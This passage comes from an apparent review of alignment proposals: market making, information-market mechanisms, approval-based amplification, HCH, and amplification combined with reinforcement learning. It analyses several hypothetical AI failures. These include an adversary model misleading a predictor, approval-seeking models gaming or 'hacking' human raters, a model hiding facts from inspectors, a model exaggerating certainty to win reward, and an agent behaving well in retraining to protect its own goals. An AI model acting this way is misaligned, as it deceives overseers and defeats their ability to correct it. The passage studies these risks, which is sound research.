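Holmes had not yet implemented the reinforcement learning or backpropagation that would adjust the models in response to their losses. M therefore couldn't learn from a bad prediction, and Adv couldn't learn which arguments change M's predictions. Hubinger's oversight terms are part of the losses, so they would have had no effect either. Holmes's abstract mentions language models acting as agents in the framework, but no human judge. Holmes claimed to have shown that existing models could play the roles, not to have evaluated the proposal.

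### Market making by prompting

Brendan Gho and seven colleagues ran a larger test in *From Competition to Coordination*, published in November 2025. Their "market maker" and "trader" correspond to M and Adv. The same language model plays both roles with different prompts. On each question:

1. M states a claim, explains its reasoning and predicts a probability.
2. The trader writes a one-sentence argument meant to move that probability as far as possible, up or down.
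3. M makes a new judgement, taking the trader's arguments so far into account.
4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until M's last three predictions lie within 0.2 of one another, or until M has made ten judgements.

One sample question is whether it is morally wrong to clean dishes with dishwashing liquid. M answers with certainty that it isn't, and the trader must support or refute that answer.

The stopping rule is loose. Predictions of 0.59, 0.50 and 0.41 would count as settled, although they are still falling and M has gone from "yes" to "no". The test also differs from Hubinger's design in more important ways:

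| Part | *AI safety via market making* | *From Competition to Coordination* |
|---|---|---|
| M | Trained to predict a human's final opinion | Untrained, prompted to answer the question |
| Adv | Trained to shift M's prediction | Untrained copy of M, prompted to shift its prediction |
| Judge | A human who reads all the arguments | None; a dataset's answer key |
| Oversight | Terms in both losses that penalise a lack of myopia | None |
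| Cross-examination | Adv can question snapshots of itself | None |

Gho and colleagues describe myopic agents as blind to past information, but Hubinger uses "myopia" to mean ignoring future rewards. Hiding the past from a model doesn't stop it from planning ahead.

The test covered 16 models and five datasets. TruthfulQA asks questions that invite common misconceptions, Scruples contains dilemmas from online advice forums, and CommonsenseQA 2.0 tests everyday knowledge and reasoning. The other two datasets are parts of ETHICS, one about justice and one about commonsense morality. The table gives the average change in accuracy from M's first judgement to its last, in percentage points:

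| Model family | TruthfulQA | Scruples | CommonsenseQA 2.0 | ETHICS Commonsense | ETHICS Justice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT (5 models) | +2.7 | +1.2 | +1.0 | +1.8 | −0.3 |
| Qwen3 (7 models) | +6.1 | +6.1 | +6.7 | +6.0 | +10.0 |
| Llama 3 (4 models) | +5.0 | +1.1 | +0.9 | +0.7 | −0.9 |

Gho and colleagues report an average of −1.00 for the GPT models on ETHICS Justice, but their five results average −0.31. Leaving out GPT-4.1 nano, the only GPT model that improved on that dataset, gives the reported figure.

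The results behind the averages vary a lot. Accuracy fell in 22 of the 80 combinations of model and dataset. Qwen 8B gained at least 11 points on every dataset, while gpt-oss-120b lost accuracy on four of the five. Llama's average on TruthfulQA depends heavily on the 70B model, which gained 17 points, while the other three gained an average of one point. There are no margins of error, so many of the smaller changes could be noise.

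Gho and colleagues argue that mid-sized models benefit most because they are capable enough to follow the arguments but still uncertain enough to change their answers. This fits the Qwen results fairly well but the GPT and Llama results badly, since GPT-4.1 nano had the largest gains in the GPT family on every dataset and the largest Llama model did best on TruthfulQA.

### Possible explanations for the gains

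The experiment had no human judge, so it can't show whether M predicts anyone's considered opinion. The answer keys for the ethics datasets reflect human judgements, but the people who made those judgements hadn't read the trader's arguments.

The test involved no training, so it can't show much about incentives either. The trader is instructed to change M's mind but is never rewarded for doing so. It is also told not to make up information, whereas the worry about Adv was that it would learn to mislead M whenever that worked. Gho and colleagues acknowledge that they assumed both models would act in good faith.

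The gains might also come from extra computation. M's first judgement takes one call to the model, while its last comes after at least two arguments and two further judgements, and sometimes after nine of each. The paper has no control for this, such as letting the same model revise its answer alone as many times or taking a majority vote over several independent answers.

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026), a later paper with many of the same authors, gives some evidence that reconsidering an answer is not enough to improve accuracy. When Llama 3.1 8B revised its own answers over three rounds, its accuracy on TruthfulQA fell from 76.4% to 67.2%. But in the 2025 test, the 8B Llama model didn't gain from market making on TruthfulQA either. Self-revision would be a more informative control for the Qwen models, where the gains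 were large.

Gho and colleagues also claim that market making was up to 8% more accurate than debate. They give no debate results and don't describe how they ran the debates, and they mention in their conclusion that debate sometimes produced larger relative gains. The claim deserves little weight until someone publishes the data.

Begin and colleagues compared debate with a different kind of market, in which ten copies of a model bet on the answer and a formula sets the price from their bets. With nine honest agents and one instructed to mislead, debate reached 74.0% accuracy and the market 67.6%. With one honest agent and nine misleading ones, debate fell to 44.0% and the market only to 59.6%. Neither result applies directly to Hubinger's design, which has no bets and no budget limiting Adv's attempts to change M's prediction.

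Their main finding was that honest copies of one model tended to make the same mistakes, with an error correlation of 0.70. Ten copies were therefore worth only about 10/(1 + 9 × 0.70) ≈ 1.4 independent forecasters. Across different model families, the correlation was about 0.40. If M and the trader are copies of one model, the trader may share M's misconceptions and fail to challenge them.

### Rewarding corrections

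Other researchers have proposed new mechanisms. In *Evidence Markets* (2026), traders can submit evidence as well as bets, and the evidence can determine which bets pay out. The proposal closest to Hubinger's is *Extrapolating Volition with Recursive Information Markets* (Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh, 2026), which describes a buyer who can read information before deciding what it is worth but doesn't know what the seller has left out. Human raters face the same problem when they score the answers of a model that knows more than they do.

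In their example, the buyer gives an event a probability of 0.1. The seller knows two facts. The first would raise the buyer's probability to 0.4, but the second partly offsets it, so a buyer who knew both would settle on 0.2. For instance, the event might be a factory's closure, where the first fact is that the factory has lost its largest customer and the second is that it has found a replacement.

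The buyer's score is the logarithm of the probability they gave to whatever happens. If the event happens, knowing only the first fact improves the score by log 0.4 − log 0.1 ≈ 1.39, and knowing both improves it by only 0.69. The buyer can't be sure the event will happen, so their estimate of the improvement is smaller: 0.31 with one fact and 0.04 with both. By either measure, a seller whose pay depends on how valuable the information looks will hide the correction.

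Hubinger's Adv would have an incentive to reveal the correction. If M takes each fact at face value, Adv earns 0.2 for the correction, but it also keeps the 0.3 it earned by misleading M with the first fact.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh propose a "marginal value mechanism" that takes that reward away. Copies of the model in training take turns to add a piece of information or pass. After each piece, the evaluator notes what they would now choose. When no copy expects to gain by adding anything, the evaluator looks back with all N pieces in hand and estimates how much each one improved the choice:

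Rₙ = E[U(xₙ) − U(xₙ₋₁) | all N pieces] − pₙ

Here xₙ is the choice after n pieces, U(x) is how well choice x turns out, and pₙ is the price of the nth piece. In the forecasting example, the choice is the probability the buyer reports and U is the score.

Suppose there is no penalty for giving either fact, and that one copy gives the first fact and the next copy gives the correction. The evaluator ends at 0.2 and scores both steps against that value. The move from 0.1 to 0.4 then looks like a mistake, so the first copy gets about −0.05, while the second gets 0.09 for the correction. The first copy would have received 0.04 if it had given both facts at once.

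The two rewards also add up to 0.04. When information is free, the total depends only on where the evaluator starts and ends, so the copies can't increase it by splitting the same evidence into smaller pieces. The flaw Christiano found in Grace's scheme was that such splitting could increase the total.

The copies could still collude. If they all withheld the correction, the evaluator would end at 0.4 and the first copy would get 0.31. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh therefore don't fix the number of turns in advance, so there can always be another copy, which would earn 0.09 by revealing the correction.

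They describe the mechanism as a generalisation of market making beyond yes-or-no forecasts. It drops Hubinger's M, and the first copy takes over the role of giving an answer that further arguments won't overturn. They prove that the first copy does this when every copy plays its best strategy and expects the later ones to do the same. It then gives information that no later copy can profitably add to, even allowing for replies to the addition, and all the others pass. If several pieces of information qualify, the first copy picks the one that looks most valuable to an evaluator who has read it.

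The proof assumes an evaluator who draws exactly the right conclusion from each piece of information, so it doesn't address Hubinger's worry that people may find some false arguments more convincing than true ones.

Even this ideal evaluator can end up with the wrong answer. Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh give an abstract counterexample that one can picture as a patient choosing between two drugs, one worth 1 and the other worth 0. The old drug looks better at first, but a study correctly favours the new one. A low-cost criticism then makes the study look worthless, and only a reanalysis costing 100 can answer the criticism.

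The first copy ought to mention the study. If it does, the next copy could earn about 1 by raising the criticism, and no copy will spend 100 on a reanalysis to win back 1. The first copy predicts this and doesn't mention the study, so the patient takes the old drug.

Pallavi Sudhir and Tran-Thanh hope to prove that the loss never exceeds the cost of defending the truth. That bound would not be very reassuring here, since the cost is 100 and the whole decision is worth 1. Hubinger's design assigns no cost to arguments, but limiting the number of rounds could have a similar effect if a true claim takes many rounds to defend.

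The paper includes a working server for trading information but no training experiment. In an earlier post, *Reinforcement learning from information bazaar feedback*, Pallavi Sudhir suggested using a model's profits from selling information instead of human ratings as its training reward. Sudhir's personal page lists a version of this idea as current work.

### Requirements for a full test

A full test of Hubinger's design would train M and Adv as separate models, using the final opinions of judges who read the arguments. Human judges would be closest to the proposal, but a weaker language model would be cheaper. The questions should have known answers that the judges can't work out alone. The experimenters would keep these answers out of training and use them to check whether the judges' final opinions are true. They would need to check separately whether M predicts those opinions, because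 M could do so perfectly even when the judges are wrong.

People would use M without Adv after training, so the most important measurement is the trained M's first prediction. Gho and colleagues instead measured the last prediction of an exchange. Hubinger hypothesized that training would make M better than the original language model at predicting what people think after seeing the relevant arguments. To test whether the arguments matter, experimenters could train another copy of that language model for just as long on the opinions of judges who had read no arguments. A comparison with debate would need the same judges and the same amount of computation.

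Adv would have to be free to lie. Arcadia Alignment's *Debate with self play best of n optimization* raises the concern that, in debates on hard-to-verify questions, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate. This concern applies equally to Adv. The judges' accuracy might rise early in training and then fall as Adv gets more persuasive, so the experimenters should measure accuracy throughout.

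Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues point out that accuracy can also be misleading, because a judge who believes everything will be right most of the time if the model is usually honest. On a sample of maths questions, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time. They therefore propose measuring how much a model gains in score by telling the truth, which is zero with a judge who believes everything. If a judge instead gives the model's answer a probability of 0.8 when the model argues for the truth and 0.6 when it argues for a falsehood, the gain is log 0.8 − log 0.6 ≈ 0.29.

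In market making, one could compare Adv's reward for its best true argument with its reward for its best false one. Both rewards should approach zero on questions M has learned to answer, so the comparison would need new questions.

Shah's coin game would be an easy first test of convergence. The experimenters would know the true number of heads and could simulate the human with a few lines of code. They could then check whether Adv learns to withhold coins and whether M ever outputs the true count.

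The oversight terms would be the hardest part, because they require a way to tell whether a model is planning beyond its current step. One could test a proposed method by training some models to plan ahead and checking whether the overseer can identify them. An experiment without oversight could still show whether the predictions settle and whether they are true, but it would omit the part of the design that Hubinger relied on to prevent deception.

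## Approval-based amplification

In approval-based amplification, M answers a question, a human rates the answer with M's help, and training makes highly rated answers more likely. Market making instead rewards M for predicting a human's opinion. Hubinger thought that training on approval gave up the best reason to trust imitative amplification, which is that its limit is a tree made up only of humans. Paul Christiano, however, had already moved from imitation to approval.

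### Approval-directed agents

The idea goes back to an essay Christiano wrote in 2014 about a human overseer called Hugh and an AI called Arthur. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if he considered it at length, then takes the action with the highest expected rating. Christiano called this approval-directed behaviour. A goal-directed agent would instead take the action it expected to produce the best outcome.

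In chess, a goal-directed program plays a winning move even if no human could see why it wins. Arthur plays the move only if Hugh would come to rate it highly. The weaker of the two therefore limits Arthur's decisions, but Christiano expected mistakes to do less damage. If Hugh rates actions carelessly, Arthur behaves carelessly and Hugh soon notices. An agent with a slightly wrong goal, by contrast, has a reason to hide the error and resist correction.

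Hugh still has to think about consequences, and his rating scale affects how much risk Arthur takes. Suppose Arthur sees a 1% chance that a bridge will collapse, but expects Hugh to know whether it will. If Hugh gives the best action a 1 and everything else a 0, driving across has an expected rating of 0.99, so Arthur drives across. Hugh can prevent this by making the ratings reflect the stakes. If a detour always got 0.995, a safe crossing 1 and a collapse 0, Arthur would take the detour.

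A commenter asked whether Arthur would manipulate Hugh into giving high ratings. Christiano replied with a case in which Arthur can either leave Hugh alone or hack Hugh's mind. With some made-up ratings, it looks like this:

| Who does the rating | Leave Hugh alone | Hack Hugh |
|---|---|---|
| Hugh as he is now | 0.8 | 0 |
| Hugh after being hacked | 0 | 1 |

An agent that wants the highest rating it can get would hack Hugh, because a hacked Hugh would give it a 1 instead of a 0.8. Arthur instead estimates the probability p that Hugh will have been hacked, and uses the same p for both options. Leaving Hugh alone scores 0.8(1 − p) and hacking him scores p, so Arthur hacks him only if p is above about 44%. Arthur has no incentive to change the judge, but Christiano conceded that Arthur's expectation of hacking Hugh could be self-fulfilling. One of his remedies was for Hugh to rate each action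 as if it had not happened. Later work on decoupled approval also separates the action taken from the action rated.

All of this works best when Hugh is very capable. Christiano proposed letting Hugh consult Arthur while rating Arthur's actions, so that the overseer improves as Arthur does. Approval-based amplification applies this idea to a model that answers questions.

### One question under two training signals

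Take the question of how to defend a computer network. In imitative amplification, the human writes a plan with M's help and M learns to reproduce it. In approval-based amplification:

1. M writes a plan.
2. The human reads it and asks M about it, for example whether it leaves the routers exposed.
3. The human rates the plan from 0 to 10.
4. The developers adjust M so that highly rated plans become more likely.

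Suppose the human would have written a decent but unremarkable plan. The two signals then treat M's possible answers quite differently:

| M's plan | Imitation | Approval |
|---|---|---|
| The one the human would have written | Best possible score | 6 |
| A better one the human would not have thought of | Penalised for differing | 9 |
| One that sounds better still but leaves a way in | Penalised for differing | 10, if the human misses the flaw |

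The developers can use reinforcement learning for step 4. A standard method, REINFORCE, changes M's parameters in the direction

(rating of A) × ∇ log p(A)

where p(A) is the probability that M gives answer A. Rohin Shah wondered why anyone would want reinforcement learning here, since its usual difficulty is working out which of many actions deserves the credit, and this setup has only one action to rate. Christiano answered that M still writes its answer a word at a time and gets no rating until the end. The whole answer counts as one step, so a per-step myopic model can pursue approval. Hubinger also noted that the overseer can fold its estimate of catastrophic risk into the same rating, so that developers need only one signal.

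### The limit of training

Repeated imitation leads to HCH. Writing out the first two rounds shows where repeated approval leads, assuming that the human works alone in the first round and that each round of training succeeds perfectly.

Under approval, the rounds are:

M₁(Q) = the answer A that a human working alone would rate highest

M₂(Q) = the answer A that a human consulting M₁ would rate highest

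Suppose the human in the second round asks M₁ for the most serious weakness in M₂'s plan. M₁ replies with the text an unaided human would rate highest as an answer, rather than the answer a human would give. The human uses this reply to rate the plan. In the third round, M₂ answers the human's questions. The tree alternates between models and humans, with the newest model at the top and the oldest at the bottom. Each model after M₁ maximises the approval of a human who consults the previous model.

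Christiano had defined this limit in 2016 under the name max-HCH, in an essay he reposted as paulfchristiano (2018), *Humans Consulting HCH*. Neither max-HCH nor the version based on prediction can be more capable than the learning algorithm behind it. Intuitively, he thought max-HCH could probably match the algorithm's full ability and the prediction version probably couldn't. He did not know whether either would keep reflecting the human's judgement. A more guarded human makes the system safer but less capable, and he left open whether a prudent human could make it both safe and capable.

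Max-HCH differs from the answer that HCH itself would rate highest, where all the ratings come from a tree of humans with no approval-seeking models inside. Another version of the essay, Arbital's *Humans consulting HCH*, says the latter is much more likely to lead to good actions. Nobody can collect HCH's ratings to train on, so Hubinger suggested approximating this by training one model by imitative amplification and then training a second model to earn the first one's approval.

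### Why Hubinger saw no guarantee

Hubinger's objection to approval-based amplification is that people can be tricked into approving of bad answers, and that the limiting tree contains many models optimised for approval. Guaranteeing outer alignment would require knowing how all of those models behave, each optimised for the approval of a different subtree. He concluded that such a guarantee "seems quite difficult".

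He considered it extremely likely that approval can be gamed, since people game one another's approval all the time. Language models do it too, for example by agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. Optimising one step at a time does not prevent this, because a single answer can flatter or mislead. The later training method MONA has the same limitation.

In most of these examples, however, people rate answers without the help that amplification is supposed to provide. Christiano hoped that the overseer would always be somewhat more capable than the model it rates. But the help comes from a model trained in the same way. When M₁ is asked to find weaknesses in a plan, it earns approval by naming weaknesses that sound serious to an unaided human, whether or not they are the real ones.

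Much depends on how hard training searches for highly rated answers. A single misleading answer that gets the top rating is enough to spoil the theoretical optimum, but a real model might never find it. In Arbital's *Imitation and justification*, Christiano suspected that gaming would not be a serious difficulty for practical approval-directed systems, though he thought it worth keeping in mind. Hubinger's premise is therefore close to certain in the limit but much less certain for any particular trained model.

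The definition implies that approval-seeking models appear throughout the tree, but it is less clear how much harm they do there. If 5% of the answers were misleading, independently of one another, a human who consulted ten of them would see at least one misleading answer about 40% of the time. Some of those wouldn't affect the rating, and the human could catch others by asking about the same thing in a different way. But the errors probably wouldn't be independent, because all ten answers come from one model, which may have learned one way of pleasing people and use it every time.

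Even if both premises hold, they show only that approval-based amplification lacks a guarantee of safety, not that it is unsafe. HCH's own guarantee is not very strong either. One commenter pointed out that HCH is trivially safe if its humans agree to answer nothing but simple arithmetic, so a claim that it is aligned means little without saying how capable it has to be. Hubinger accepted the point and said he really believed that carefully instructed humans would be more likely to produce an uncompetitive HCH than an unaligned one. The remaining advantage of imitation is that people can at least reason about a tree of humans.

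Hubinger also worried about inner alignment, because approval rewards M for fooling the human who inspects it for signs of deception. M could learn to hide facts during inspection or to obscure its own workings. He allowed that training M to be useful to the human might instead make the human a better inspector.

### When the overseer is too good to copy

Wei Dai explained why Christiano and Ought, a research organisation that ran experiments on dividing up questions, had moved from imitation to approval. The explanation summarised a 2019 email conversation between Dai, Hubinger, Christiano and William Saunders. Christiano was mainly concerned that Amp(M) would eventually become more capable than any model of M's type could be. M would then be unable to copy it, and the closest imitation might be useless unless developers had a sophisticated notion of "close".

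Arbital's *Against mimicry* describes a human who stacks blocks successfully in about three seconds 95% of the time and knocks the pile over the other 5%. A robot can't stack the blocks that fast, but it can stack them in ten seconds or knock the pile over just as the human does. A robot that always knocks the pile over matches the human 5% of the time, while one that stacks slowly never does, because the human never stacks slowly. So by many natural measures, the robot that always fails is the best imitator. But a human rating the attempts would prefer slow stacking.

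Another researcher doubted that the example would matter much, since a better measure of distance could treat slow stacking as nearly the same as fast stacking. Written answers are harder, because there may be no good automatic measure of how far apart two arguments are. A limited M might reproduce the length and confident tone of Amp(M)'s answer but lose the reasoning. *Predicting HCH using expert advice* looked for a principled definition of the best prediction a limited system can make. The most natural definition for predicting a human does not, in general, give good predictions of HCH, though it does give a similar process that may be useful.

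Dai suggested that the overseer could simplify its answers, as a teacher does for a child, then gradually make them harder, and make them easier again when M stopped learning. No one replied, but Christiano had worked out something similar in Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway*. He thought approval suited weak systems, which are unlikely to fool anyone, and imitation suited systems strong enough to copy people. Real systems might be strong in some ways and weak in others, so they might be able to manipulate a human but not imitate one.

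His compromise is a game with three players. Hugh has to do the task properly while making his work look like Arthur's, and Arthur tries to make its work look like Hugh's. A second AI, Eva, tries to tell them apart. In the block example, Hugh could learn to stack slowly, which Arthur can copy. Hugh never sees Arthur's attempt at the task, so Arthur can't use it to manipulate him.

Arthur learns from the game only what he and Hugh can do in the same way. If Hugh can only walk and Arthur can only crawl, Arthur doesn't learn to move at all. Hugh also needs to understand how Eva tells him and Arthur apart, or he can't adjust.

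### Approval-seeking inside imitation

In *Reinforcement Learning in the Iterated Amplification Framework*, Saunders (posting as William_S, 2019) questioned whether the two kinds of amplification were very different. He compared two ways of updating M on a question. In one, which he called imitation, the overseer samples many answers, keeps the one it rates highest and trains M to give that answer. In the other, M proposes an answer and training raises the probability of that answer according to its rating. With unlimited computation and perfect distillation, both converge on the answer that Amp(M) rates highest.

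Dai and Shah replied that neither of these was imitation. If Amp(M) would have done only a limited search, an imitator should reproduce the result of that search. Shah said that one could collect Amp(M)'s own answers to many questions and train M on them.

Saunders said he meant imitating a human who is allowed to do anything, including searching through every possible answer for the one that scores best. Nothing in imitative amplification prevents this, and HCH would then contain the same kind of optimisation for approval that Hubinger objected to. Hubinger replied that the humans could be instructed not to run searches like this, but Saunders thought it could take a lot more alignment work to write instructions that ruled out dangerous searches and still left the system highly capable.

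This seems right but incomplete, because the amount of searching matters. Suppose one answer in a million would trick the human into giving it the top rating. A human who compares ten candidates has about a 1 in 100,000 chance of seeing one. A training process that samples ten million is almost certain to find one, and will then make M more likely to give it. Approval-based training includes a large search like this by design, which imitation allows but doesn't require.

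Dai raised this problem with Saunders, who agreed that training might find such answers but said that imitation had the same problem. Saunders hoped the overseer could spend more effort on each evaluation as the number of samples grew, or could reject many good answers to avoid accepting a bad one. He described both hopes as promises not yet fulfilled. Dai suggested quantilisation, which means choosing at random from the top-rated answers instead of always taking the highest-rated one. In the example above, choosing from the top 1% would yield a misleading answer only once in 10,000 times.

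Christiano thought such limits were tricky but might help. He argued that the overseer's weaknesses needed fixing anyway, because searching many actions for the one with the highest rating is so useful that a competitive system would have to be able to do it safely. He mostly hoped to fix them through what he called security amplification, which would make the overseer harder to fool by breaking its work into small pieces. He said this would remove only the weaknesses that came from the human, not those that training introduced. Another commenter replied that a search run by the overseer was still likely to be safer than one run by the training process, because the overseer knows the particular situation and can decide how many candidates to try, whereas developers have to set the limits on training in advance.

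Saunders thought imitative amplification seemed safer overall. He wanted to use it wherever a problem could be solved without searching, and to fall back on approval elsewhere. But he worried that many problems might require search. For example, he did not see how imitation could discover better ways of splitting up questions than the humans already used. He also noted that developers could restrict approval-based systems, for instance by having a sceptical judge quickly reject anything the judge didn't understand.

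Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six published arguments that a sufficiently advanced imitator of humans would pose a risk of human extinction, including the argument from deceptive alignment. They consider the imitation of humans, whereas in imitative amplification M soon imitates a human who relies on M.

### Whether judging is easier than producing

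People can often recognise a good idea that they could not have come up with. If that holds for the questions that matter, approval has two advantages over imitation. The human can give more informative feedback for the same effort, so M may learn faster. M can also go beyond what the human would have written, as with the better network plan. Hubinger accepted both possibilities, but was less sure about the speed of learning. With imitation, a capable language model could automatically measure the distance between two answers, which might also be a rich signal and easier to train on.

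He was also wary of the extra ideas, since some might be convincing but wrong. Developers will notice a bad idea that fails as soon as someone tries it, but if it takes years to fail, approval-based amplification may look better than imitation for all of that time. The argument that relies on judging being easy is therefore strongest for questions such as mathematical proofs, where a careful reader can find the flaw in the text, and weakest for long-term plans.

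Richard Ngo, another AI safety researcher, raised this objection to approval in general. Suppose an agent sends an email. With ordinary rewards, the supervisor can wait for the reply and reward the agent if it is good. With approval, the supervisor has to decide immediately whether sending the email was wise, which requires predicting the outcome, the hard part of the task. The supervisor could instead rate every action after seeing the results, but Ngo pointed out that an agent could then benefit from a series of actions that gradually misled the supervisor.

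Ngo also argued that the two kinds of feedback are formally interchangeable. Any set of approval ratings can be turned into rewards:

reward = approval of this action − γ × approval of the best next action

Here γ is how much the agent values the next step relative to this one. A far-sighted agent trained on these rewards has the same best policy as a short-sighted one trained on the ratings. For example, if an action is rated 0.9, the best next action would be rated 0.8, and γ is 1, then the reward is 0.9 − 0.8 = 0.1.

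Shah agreed with the mathematics but saw no reason to make the conversion. The agent can already learn from the ratings which actions are good, and with rewards it would have to work that out again. His main argument for approval was that small mistakes in a reward can encourage catastrophic behaviour, whereas small mistakes in approval probably won't. He cited a boat-racing agent that learned to go round in circles because this earned points. A human rating each move would not have approved of the circling. Ngo thought that a supervisor watching closely enough to withhold approval could also correct the reward.

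Shah and Ngo eventually traced much of their disagreement to the supervisor's ability. Shah agreed that a supervisor less intelligent than the agent would probably have to judge by results. But he expected amplification to keep the supervisor more intelligent than the agent, and such a supervisor could recognise good actions in other ways. Ngo said that this depended on what happens during amplification and that he would need to think about it more.

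### Rating answers by their distance from the human's own

Hubinger mentioned one way approval-based amplification might still lead to HCH. The human first writes an answer with M's help, then looks at M's answer and rates how close the two are. M gets the highest rating when it gives exactly the human's answer, so training converges to M = Amp(M), as in imitative amplification.

Using a rater's score would also help with the block-stacking example. A person can see that stacking slowly is closer to stacking quickly than knocking the pile over is, even if no formula captures the difference. *Against mimicry* suggests, as one possible response, maximising a rater's score for how well an action reproduces the intended behaviour.

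But Hubinger was pretty sceptical because the human still reads M's answer before rating it. What the human has already written is fixed, but M's answer can still change what the human counts as close to it. Suppose the human's plan is to isolate the routers, and M recommends leaving them connected behind a new filter. M's answer might persuade the human that the filter is isolation in every way that matters, and get a 9. An automatic measure can't be persuaded like this, but it has trouble with the blocks. In Christiano's three-player game, Eva makes the comparison, so Hugh doesn't look at Arthur's answer.

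Rating by distance also loses the advantage that judging an answer is easier than producing one. The human has to produce a full answer to every training question, and M is not rewarded for giving a better answer than the human's.

### The idea without amplification

A 2026 post, *“Act-based approval-directed agents”, for IDA skeptics*, tries to salvage Christiano's original agent without the training methods he proposed for it. (IDA is iterated distillation and amplification.) Its author has never believed that those methods would work very well, and expects systems trained by them to be too weak either to cause the dangers of superintelligent AI or to prevent them. But the author thinks the idea of an agent guided by approval may still have some value.

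The post builds on a comparison that Abram Demski made in 2018. An agent told to maximise the output of a utility function may edit the function to give a higher number. One fix is for the agent to evaluate every plan with its current function, which would give a low score to the plan to edit it. Similarly, an agent told to maximise a human's rating may deceive or brainwash the human. If the human evaluates the plan before the agent carries it out, brainwashing gets a low score. The example of hacking Hugh illustrates the same distinction.

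Approval-based amplification only partly achieves this. The human rates M's answer after reading it, so an answer that distorts the human's judgement can still get a high score. A myopic M would at least have no reason to use earlier answers to influence how the human rates later ones. Hubinger thought checking M for myopia could be a way to produce approval-directed agents.

The post takes two difficulties from Demski. First, a person can't inspect the billions or trillions of plans that an AI would consider, so the AI needs a learned stand-in for the person, which may be wrong. Second, the person may not understand the plans. An AI inventing nanotechnology would consider ideas that its supervisor doesn't understand, and the stand-in would understand them no better.

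The author doesn't accept Christiano's solutions to these problems and looks to human psychology instead. Suppose Alex admires Hugh, who values honesty. Alex wants Hugh's approval, but wouldn't want to get it by tricking Hugh into thinking Alex is honest. Even if the trick might later impress Hugh, Alex already imagines how appalled Hugh would be by it. The author attributes this to an innate drive, "Approval Reward", that makes people feel pleasure when they think of themselves as someone their idols would admire. If brains can work like this, an AI with a similar design might too.

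This is evidence that an intelligent agent can have such motivation, though the drive is a hypothesis, and the post concedes that other motives can outweigh it. The post offers no method for giving it to an AI, and its answer to whether such motivation leads to safe AI is "I don't know!"

One commenter suspected that people face the same problem with plans their judges can't follow. Perhaps the most brilliant people tend to choose mathematics over philosophy or long-term strategy because others can check work in mathematics. If so, human psychology doesn't prove that the problem can be solved. The author replied that the post was about something narrower. A physicist may take pride in meeting the standards of Jesus or a cartoon character, even though neither ever judged physics research. The commenter then asked what would correct the physicist if the imagined approval drifted from what is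 good. The author answered only that people sometimes act on such a self-image, even when they expect those they care about to despise them for it, and that studying how this works might be useful.

Another commenter disagreed with the dismissal of amplification, citing GPT-5.4 Pro's solution to an open problem from the FrontierMath benchmark. That counts against general pessimism about what language models can do, but GPT-5.4 Pro's developers didn't train it by iterated amplification. To deal with plans that the supervisor can't understand, the commenter proposed rewarding the AI for explanations that the simulated human can follow and check by rerunning the experiments. The commenter also worried that many copies of a model working together might start seeking approval from one another instead of from people.

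## Amplification combined with reinforcement learning

Approval-based amplification trains M on a human's ratings instead of on imitation. Two other designs keep imitation and add a reward from an environment, such as a game or a simulation. In the single-model design, M learns from both signals. In the two-model design, the reward trains a separate agent, which the developers later discard.

### Reasons for adding a reward

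Imitating people may not produce the most capable AI. *A dilemma for prosaic AI alignment* (2019) describes a scenario in which the best route to general intelligence is to train neural networks on a large collection of video games. Developers who want a safe question-answerer could train one from scratch to debate before human judges, but it would be much weaker than their rivals' systems. They could instead train it on the games first and then retrain it to debate, but by then it might have its own objectives and behave well during retraining only to protect them.

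In the comments, Hubinger said that amplification and debate depended on language alone being enough. He thought it probably would be, at least for work such as designing the next AI system. Christiano doubted that a model trained only to predict text or human demonstrations could compete, but he saw no need to rely on language alone, because developers could train on the safety objective and any other objectives at the same time.

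Christiano imagined an agent and a question-answerer that improve together, so that the question-answerer "knows everything the agent knows". A question-answerer added afterwards could not draw on the patterns the agent had learned from its main task. It would know less than the agent, so it could not help people reward the agent well or specify what counts as catastrophic behaviour.

Shah saw two possible reasons for adding a reward. First, some tasks, such as Atari games, suit reinforcement learning and might quickly teach M useful representations. Second, M may be unable to imitate perfectly, and imitation can then favour the wrong behaviour. Hubinger said he had the second reason in mind. In Arbital's block-stacking example, a reward for a standing pile would favour stacking slowly over knocking the pile down.

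### One model with three losses

In the single-model design, M's answers count as actions. Suppose the environment is a simulated computer network under attack. The human asks M what to do, acts with the help of its answers, and earns a reward equal to the share of attacks that fail. Hubinger has the developers train M to do three things at once: reproduce the answers of Amp(M), increase the reward that Amp(M) earns, and reduce the probability of catastrophe that Amp(M) estimates. One can write the joint loss as:

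L(M) = D − λR + μC

Here D is the distance between M's answers and those of Amp(M), R is the reward, and C is the estimated probability of catastrophe. The weights λ and μ set how much the reward and the catastrophe penalty count relative to imitation.

Suppose M can recommend either of two plans, and Amp(M) sees no risk of catastrophe in either. The conventional plan is close to what Amp(M) would have written, with an imitation loss of 0.1, and stops half the attacks, for a reward of 0.5. The unusual plan has an imitation loss of 0.6 and a reward of 0.9. Training favours the plan with the lower total:

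| Reward weight λ | Conventional plan (0.1 − 0.5λ) | Unusual plan (0.6 − 0.9λ) | Favoured plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.6 | Conventional |
| 1 | −0.4 | −0.3 | Conventional |
| 1.25 | −0.525 | −0.525 | Tie |
| 2 | −0.9 | −1.2 | Unusual |

The unusual plan adds 0.5 to the imitation loss and 0.4 to the reward, so the preference switches at λ = 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. If Amp(M) estimated a 1% chance of catastrophe from a model that recommends the unusual plan, and μ were 10, the catastrophe penalty would add another 0.1 to the loss and move the switch to λ = 0.6/0.4 = 1.5.

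The imitation losses also change during training, because Amp(M) includes M. If the human tries the unusual plan, understands why it works and starts to recommend it, the plan's imitation loss falls. Imitation will then preserve a plan that M found through the reward. If the human would never write such a plan, the reward and imitation terms stay in conflict.

The reward could make oversight easier or harder. M has to learn to present information in a way the human can use, which Hubinger thought might make M much more transparent. But training M to change what the human does could also teach it to trick the human. For example, if a cautious human hesitates to isolate a router that M rates as probably infected, M could get a higher reward by calling the infection certain. The imitation term discourages this exaggeration only if Amp(M) would have answered honestly.

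### Annealing and constraints

Developers can change the weights during training. Annealing a term means gradually reducing its influence to zero, and the choice of term determines what M becomes in the limit.

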